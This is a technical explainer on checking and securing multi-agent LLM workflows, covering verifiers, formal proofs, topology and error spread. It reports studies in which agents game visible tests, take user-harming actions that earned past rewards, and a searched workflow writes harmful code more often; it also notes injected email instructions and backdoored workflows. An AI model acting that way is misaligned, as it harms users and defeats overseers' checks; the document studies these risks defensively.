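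Another option is to check the intermediate steps during a run. This works for single agents, but teams of agents produce more varied runs and can fail in more places. *MAS-ProVe* (Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps multi-agent systems, using six of them on math and search tasks. The study used three kinds of verifier: a general language model acting as a judge, a model trained to score outputs, and a model trained to score reasoning steps. The verifiers checked either each agent's output or each full round of work. Jwalapuram and colleagues cite *MAS-ProVe* among studies showing that debate and verification in multi-agent systems can be unstable.

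One difficulty is deciding how much context to give a verifier. In the cancellation-deadline example, a verifier could catch the wrong date only if it received the contract along with the extractor's output. But longer prompts cost more and may contain a lot of irrelevant text.

Checks on single agents look more promising. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that success rates on two agent benchmarks rose steadily as a verifier chose among more candidate actions at each step, from one to nine. Choosing among complete answers raised accuracy on AIME from 71.5% to 90.0%. Part of these gains comes from having more attempts to choose from, so they don't show that the same checks would improve coordination between agents.

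### What can be proved?

Tests cover a sample of cases, while a proof covers all of them. This small workflow pays invoices that arrive by email:

```
def pay_invoice(email):
    bill = call(EXTRACT, email)       # a model reads the amount and payee
    if not human_approves(bill):
        return "not paid"
    pay(bill)                         # the only line that moves money
    return "paid"
```

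We can prove that this workflow never makes a payment before a person approves it. Only one line of code can make a payment, and the workflow can reach that line only after approval. The proof allows the model to return anything, so it holds even if the model misreads the email or the email contains malicious instructions. It does assume that `human_approves` works, that the model has no payment tool of its own, and that nothing changes the bill between approval and payment.

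Nobody can prove in the same way that the amount is right. The proof would have to cover what the model returns for every possible email, and nobody has a formal description of the model's behavior. "The right amount" also has no formal definition that covers every email. The approval step doesn't guarantee that the amount is right either, because a person can approve a wrong bill.

Some tasks allow a stronger guarantee. A program can check a finished Sudoku grid against the clues, so one can prove that a workflow returns either a valid solution or none, though not that the model will find one.

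Formal verification of agents is older than language models. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) describes MCMAS, a program that checks properties of multi-agent systems but needs a full formal description of the agents and their environment. *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) argues that testing is probably insufficient for agents because their behavior is dynamic, but notes that researchers have barely studied proof assistants for this purpose. Both papers deal with agents whose rules a programmer wrote, so their methods apply more easily to a workflow's code than to the model calls inside it.

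ARTIC combines the two. It comes with a proof that a compiled workflow is faithful to the original text if each of its parts is. The proof is sound, but language models judge whether each part is faithful, using a limited number of simulated cases, so the conclusion is no more certain than those judgments. If a workflow has eight parts and each judgment is right 97% of the time, independently of the others, all eight will be right only 78% of the time.

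Proofs about the order of steps also become harder when a model chooses its own actions. If a tool-using agent in the invoice workflow had access to `pay`, the order of the code would no longer guarantee approval before payment. The software that runs the agent would have to block the payment until it had a record of the approval. AgentSpec, a system from 2025, enforces rules on agents at run time in this way. Geambasu and colleagues point out that a workflow fixed in advance allows both static analysis before use and tracking of sensitive data during the run.

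### A store of tested workflows

Geambasu and colleagues propose that personal assistants should choose from a shared store of tested workflows instead of improvising a plan for every request. Their paper describes an architecture and contains no experiments. When the store has no suitable workflow, a team of software-engineering agents would design, test and attack a new one, and human experts would review it where needed. Other users could then reuse the workflow, which would spread the effort of developing it across many users.

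Their example is the request "Book the Airbnb hotel that Bob recommended in his recent email." A quickly written script might search the inbox for "Bob" and "airbnb", have a model extract the details, and make the booking. It could pick the wrong Bob or follow instructions hidden in a malicious email. With more time, designers might add a booking button to emails that recommend accommodation, and show it only for trusted sites. The user would then choose the email. An attack on the model that classifies emails could at worst put a button in the wrong place. The model could still extract the wrong dates, so the workflow would need testing.

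The store would also have to match each request to the right workflow. A workflow tested for hotel bookings might fail on a request for a three-month rental, even if the descriptions sound similar. Testing each workflow separately also doesn't test combinations of them. Twenty workflows can form 400 sequences of two and 8,000 sequences of three, counting repeats. Geambasu and colleagues accept that chaining workflows, or improvising while the store prepares a new one, gives up some reliability for flexibility.

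A shared store would be a target for attackers too. They could trick the engineering agents into producing a workflow with a hidden backdoor, or publish one that intercepts requests meant for a trusted workflow. The store would therefore have to protect its testing process and search function as well as the workflows.

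## How do errors and unsafe behaviour spread through a workflow?

Testing each part of a workflow separately doesn't show what happens when one agent reads another's mistake. The second agent may correct the mistake, ignore it or build on it, and the topology determines how many agents see it. The same is true of unsafe behavior, such as writing malware on request or cheating on a test.

### Which tasks gain from a team

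Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They used six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which made 260 combinations after one model became unavailable partway through. Every system had the same tools and task prompts. The teams usually had three working agents and differed in who read whose output:

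- **Independent** agents work alone, and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralized** teams have a coordinator that hands out the work and reads the results, for up to five rounds.
- **Decentralized** teams debate for three rounds.
- **Hybrid** teams have a coordinator, and the workers can also message each other.

These are the average success rates for a single agent and the first three kinds of team:

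| Task | One agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Research questions | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| Software bugs | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% | – |

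Financial research is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator combines their findings. But a single agent can craft an item in the game in about three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting. The centralized team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among different agents, although every agent could already see the inventory.

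The last two rows cover only 20 tasks each, so a single model's score there can be off by about 20 points. The budgets were also less equal than they were designed to be. The researchers report that all systems used the same number of reasoning tokens, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per token as the centralized team. The two succeeded about equally often overall, so the team must have used far more tokens in total.

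Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust finding and cite a p-value of 0.004, but that p-value is for a different result, that teams do better on tasks that are also easier for one agent. In the same analysis, which accounts for there being only six benchmarks, the term for a shrinking benefit from extra agents has a p-value of 0.105. The 45% rule fits these six benchmarks reasonably well but may not hold for others.

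### What "17.2 times" measures

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. It would be easy to conclude that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes, but the paper has two measures of amplification, and these figures come from the less familiar one:

```
task-level  = share of tasks the team fails / share of tasks one agent fails
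trace-level = extra work that arises from coordination failures between agents,
              estimated from the tokens in the traces
```

The figures 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level, on a scale where a single agent scores 1. Kim and colleagues define this measure only in words, so readers can't recompute it.

The task-level measure gives a much less dramatic result. In the paper's summary table, the single agent succeeds on 46.6% of tasks, independent agents on 37.0% and centralized teams on 46.3%:

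```
independent:  (1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 1.18
centralized:  (1 − 0.463) / (1 − 0.466) = 1.01
```

A team that failed every task would score only 1.87, because the single agent already fails more than half of them.

The trace-level figures don't fit their own definition well either. Independent agents have the highest amplification, even though they never exchange messages and the researchers found no coordination failures among them when they counted error types. In the researchers' statistical model, amplification had no significant effect of its own on success (p = 0.66).

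Agents left out an established fact at a rate of 24.1% when they worked independently and 8.3% when they had a coordinator. The rates for contradictions were 16.8% and 9.1%, so a coordinator seems to catch some errors. Coordination failures rose from 1.8% in centralized teams to 12.4% in hybrid teams, which add messages between the workers.

The independent team's last step pastes the outputs together, so one wrong output can spoil the result even if the other two are right. A majority vote would reject the wrong output, so none of this counts against voting.

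### When discussion makes an error grow

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe the spread of a false claim with a model much like those for epidemics. In each round, an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ, the correction rate. An agent that doesn't hold it can pick it up from each agent whose output it reads. Each of those who hold the claim passes it on with probability β, the spread rate. If s_i is the probability that agent i holds the claim, then:

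```
next s_i = (1 − δ) × s_i
         + (1 − s_i) × [1 − product of (1 − β × s_j) over every agent j that i reads]
```

The bracket is the chance that at least one of them passes the claim on. While few agents hold the claim, the equation simplifies to:

```
next s ≈ [(1 − δ) × I + β × A] × s
```

Here s lists the probabilities for all agents, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves the list unchanged. The connection matrix A has a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. Its largest eigenvalue, λ, measures how strongly the network multiplies a message that keeps circulating. If every agent reads the same number of other agents, λ is that number. In the long run, the claim's reach is multiplied by about 1 − δ + βλ per round, so it grows when βλ is greater than δ.

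Take five agents with a spread rate of 0.1 and a correction rate of 0.3:

| Topology | λ | βλ | Factor per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone | 4 | 0.4 | 1.1 | Grows |
| Star (one hub, four workers) | 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Dies out |
| One-way pipeline | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | Dies out |

In the full equation, a claim that "grows" in the fully connected team spreads only until each agent holds it about 22% of the time. A claim that starts with one agent in five is already at 20%, so it hardly spreads. In the star, a claim that starts at the hub eventually "dies out", but the expected number of agents that hold it rises from 1 to 1.1 in the first round before it falls.

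The condition concerns discussions in which messages can loop back to earlier agents. In any workflow without loops, including the small workflow of three solvers, an aggregator and a checker, λ is 0. The retry version has a loop because the checker's notes go back to all three solvers, and its λ is the cube root of 3, or about 1.44. With a correction rate of 0.3, an error would grow in this version if the spread rate were above 0.21.

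A one-way pipeline can carry an error to the end. In Xie and colleagues' test of a five-agent pipeline, a planted message reached 92% of the agents within five rounds. The fitted spread rate was 0.92 and the correction rate 0.005. The model predicts that the message will eventually disappear, but at that correction rate its reach would take well over a hundred rounds to fall by half. For a pipeline that runs once, the useful number is the chance that an error survives every handoff. If each agent adopts an upstream error 90% of the time, the error survives four handoffs 66% of the time.

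### How well does the model fit real agents?

The planted message in that test was a meaningless code word, and an agent counted as infected once it repeated the word. Agents had no reason to reject it, so the fitted correction rates were, unsurprisingly, close to zero. The test shows how text spreads through a team, but not how readily agents believe something false.

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues planted a more realistic claim, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the first agent's instructions. They tested teams built with six popular software frameworks. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the claim, even in teams with a reviewer. In the two star-shaped teams, a claim that started at the hub reached all the agents, while one that started with a worker reached 10% of them in one team and 16% in the other. However, the notice was plausible and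 models generally follow their instructions, so agents would probably resist an obvious mistake better.

The researchers then added a filter that splits each message into separate claims, checks them, and sends the message back if a claim contradicts something already confirmed. In a star-shaped team, one version of the filter cut the fitted spread rate from 0.42 to 0.07 and the share of agents that ended up with a planted claim from 80% to 18%. The condition for growth still held because the fitted correction rate was now zero. In a short run, slowing the spread may therefore matter more than getting below the growth threshold.

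The filter also had to be able to stop a message. When the researchers let it check claims but not block them or send them back, the final output avoided the planted claim in only 3% of runs, compared with 2% without a filter. A checker in a workflow has the same limitation if its verdict doesn't affect what happens next.

### The influence of whoever goes first

In a pipeline, an early judgment can sway the later ones even when it contains no factual error. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, had four agents decide on invented credit applications one after another. The agents played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, and the researchers tried all 24 orders. With a small Llama model, the approval rate ranged from 67% to over 95% depending on the order. Teams approved the fewest applications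 when the risk manager went first and the most when the data scientist did. (The paper also mentions a range of 59 points for small models, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.)

Larger models agreed with each other more. Agents with 70 billion parameters or more agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected almost no errors, while small models corrected about 20%. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that the larger models defer to whichever agent spoke first. Another explanation is that copies of a capable model often reach the same decision without influencing each other, as DyLAN's agents did. Comparing the agents' decisions in the pipeline with the decisions they make alone would help distinguish the two explanations.

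When the four agents decided separately and a judge combined their decisions, order no longer mattered. But with the small model, this system approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with low credit scores. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, approval rates ranged from 75% for low scores to 90% for high ones. Preventing agents from influencing each other doesn't help much if the model that combines their answers is itself biased.

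### Does splitting a task keep errors out?

A coordinator that reads only summaries sees less text, and so fewer mistakes. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) argues that this is the main benefit of splitting a task, because splitting can't increase the information that reaches the final answer.

Suppose a task requires N findings, such as facts from different web pages. An agent that reads b items passes on each one with probability C × b^(−δ), where C is the chance that a single item survives when it is the only one. (This δ measures how quickly crowding lowers that chance. It has nothing to do with the correction rate.) One agent that reads everything delivers:

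```
N × C × N^(−δ)  =  C × N^(1 − δ)
```

With two levels, each agent reads only √N items, but every finding has to survive twice:

```
N × [C × (√N)^(−δ)]²  =  C² × N^(1 − δ)
```

The benefit of shorter inputs cancels out exactly, leaving an extra factor of C. He estimates C at 0.57 and δ at 0.34 from records of AI research agents, and adds a 6% chance that a subordinate agent misunderstands its instructions. Of 100 findings, one agent would deliver about 12 and a two-level team about 6.

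Having the top agent read summaries improves what He calls integrity, the chance that nothing wrong enters that agent's context. If each finding or summary has a 2% chance of being wrong, an agent that reads all 100 findings has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of encountering no errors, while a coordinator that reads ten summaries has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰).

This calculation assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to contain an error than a single finding. In He's model, an agent that reads ten items passes on each of them about 26% of the time, so it should also pass on about 26% of the wrong ones. The coordinator would then avoid all errors with probability (1 − 0.02 × 0.26)¹⁰⁰, or 59%. That is still much better than 13%, but only because the coordinator sees fewer findings. The share of those findings that are wrong is still 2%. To lower it, the agents below would have to drop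 false findings at a higher rate than true ones, and the model includes no such checking.

The estimate of C is also open to question. To produce it, He took cases in which a search returned a single result and counted how often the agent mentioned that result in its next turn. This method counts an agent that skips an irrelevant page as having lost a finding, so the true loss is probably smaller. The records also come from agents working alone, and He assumes that the same rates apply when one agent summarizes for another.

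Some workflows avoid this loss. The expert-built finance workflow, which did far better than a single GPT-5 call, gave a Python program the exact dates to compare, so nothing was lost in a summary. The argument also doesn't apply to voting, because solvers that answer the same question back each other up, whereas He's agents each hold different findings.

It also does not contradict the gains that Kim and colleagues found in financial research, because the systems in He's comparison start with the same number of findings, while a team may collect more. When the systems in He's comparison spend the same amount, two levels deliver more than one from about 400 findings upward. That is far more than most jobs involve, since the typical coding session in He's data has 22 to 40 tool results.

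### A search that made a workflow less safe

A search can also make a system less safe without anyone intending it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) called this "misevolution" and tested for it in several kinds of self-improving agent, including AFlow. They ran an AFlow search for 20 rounds on HumanEval's Python problems, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the backbone. The search started from a single call and scored workflows only on how well they solved the problems.

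The researchers then gave the original call and the best workflow a benchmark of requests for harmful software:

| System | Refused | Produced harmful code |
|---|---|---|
| Single call, before the search | 36.3% | 54.4% |
| Best workflow | 5.6% | 83.1% |
| Best workflow with a safety instruction | 13.1% | 77.5% |

The workflow generates three solutions independently, and an aggregator picks one. No part of this looks dangerous. Shao and colleagues attribute the change to the aggregator's tendency to pick fuller answers. In their example, it picked a draft with working code to communicate with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages simulating that contact. The same tendency would usually improve the result on an ordinary programming problem.

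A rough calculation supports this account. If each of the three drafts independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals 4.8% of the time (0.363³). An aggregator that picks code whenever any draft contains it would therefore refuse 4.8% of requests, close to the measured 5.6%. However, the researchers ran the model at a temperature of 0.1, where repeated drafts tend to be similar. If the three drafts for each request had always been all code or all refusals, the refusal rate would have stayed at 36.3%. Part of the drop may therefore have come from the generating step. Running that step alone on the same requests would show how much.

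The safety instruction, which told the aggregator to pay attention to safety when it combined the answers, restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals. An instruction to the aggregator can't help when all three drafts contain harmful code, and the model may not follow it when only some do. A fixed rule, such as refusing whenever at least two of the three drafts are refusals, would be more dependable. The workflow would then refuse about 30% of requests if the drafts were independent and 36% if they always agreed.

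The experiment used one model and one finished workflow, so it doesn't show how often a search has this effect. The original call also wrote harmful code for more than half of the requests already. A model that refuses almost every time would give the aggregator few harmful answers to choose from. Still, AFlow often produces an ensemble of this kind, and a person who built the same ensemble by hand would run the same risk.

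### Could cheating spread between agents?

An agent might also copy a way of cheating that it has seen succeed. Shao and colleagues tested something close to this on seven models. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of earlier actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro chose actions that had succeeded before but went against the interests of users or others involved. In one medical case, Gemini-2.5-Pro offered a user who had been shot only reassurance and a suggestion to breathe deeply. Without the histories, none of the models took an unsafe action.

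These histories represented an agent's own past work, not a teammate's, so the experiment doesn't show that cheating spreads through a team. But a teammate's message also reaches a model as text in its prompt, so it could have a similar effect. A test would compare how often agents cheat when working alone with how often they cheat after reading about a teammate's successful cheat.

A checker might even help a cheat spread. The retry workflow gives the solvers the checker's reason for rejecting an answer. If that reason describes a cheat, all three solvers receive the description before their next attempt, and one might try a version that the checker misses. A safer design would leave out the description and ask for a fresh solution.

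An automatic search could make the problem worse. If a workflow's agents learn from each other how to fool the scoring program, the workflow's score rises, and the search keeps the connections that spread the trick.

### What a search would have to measure

A search that scores only accuracy has no reason to avoid any of these effects. Suppose it compares two workflows with a single call, and it also tests how they respond to harmful requests and to a false claim planted in one agent's output (the numbers are invented):

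| System | Accuracy | Refuses harmful requests | Final answer adopts the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 78% | 36% | – |
| Workflow A | 83% | 6% | 40% |
| Workflow B | 82% | 35% | 15% |

On accuracy alone, the search would pick workflow A. Adding refusals of harmful requests to the score helps only if they have enough weight. With a hundredth of the weight of accuracy, A still scores higher, by 83.06 to 82.35, but with a tenth, B does. A firmer approach is to reject any workflow that refuses clearly fewer harmful requests than the single call, then choose the most accurate of the rest. The search would also have to include harmless requests, or a workflow could pass by refusing everything.

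The extra compute would be modest. Testing 20 candidates on 100 harmful requests would take about 8,000 calls if each workflow makes four calls per request, compared with roughly 48,000 for AFlow's search on MATH. A hundred requests are enough to detect a fall from 36% to 6%, since the typical error is about five percentage points. Reliably detecting a fall of five points would take closer to a thousand requests.

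The test should plant an error at each agent in turn, because a mistake at the hub can spread much further than one at the edge. It should also plant corrections, because a workflow whose agents ignore each other would never spread an error but would never benefit from another agent's good idea either. For pipelines, the search could run the agents in several orders and check how often the final decision changes.

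Cheating is harder to measure because it raises the score that the search is trying to maximize. The search could score each workflow again with tests that its agents can't see or influence. If a program passes 90% of the visible tests but only 60% of the hidden ones, the agents may have learned to satisfy the visible tests instead of solving the problem. The search could then repeat the run with one agent told to cheat and count how many of the others also cheat.
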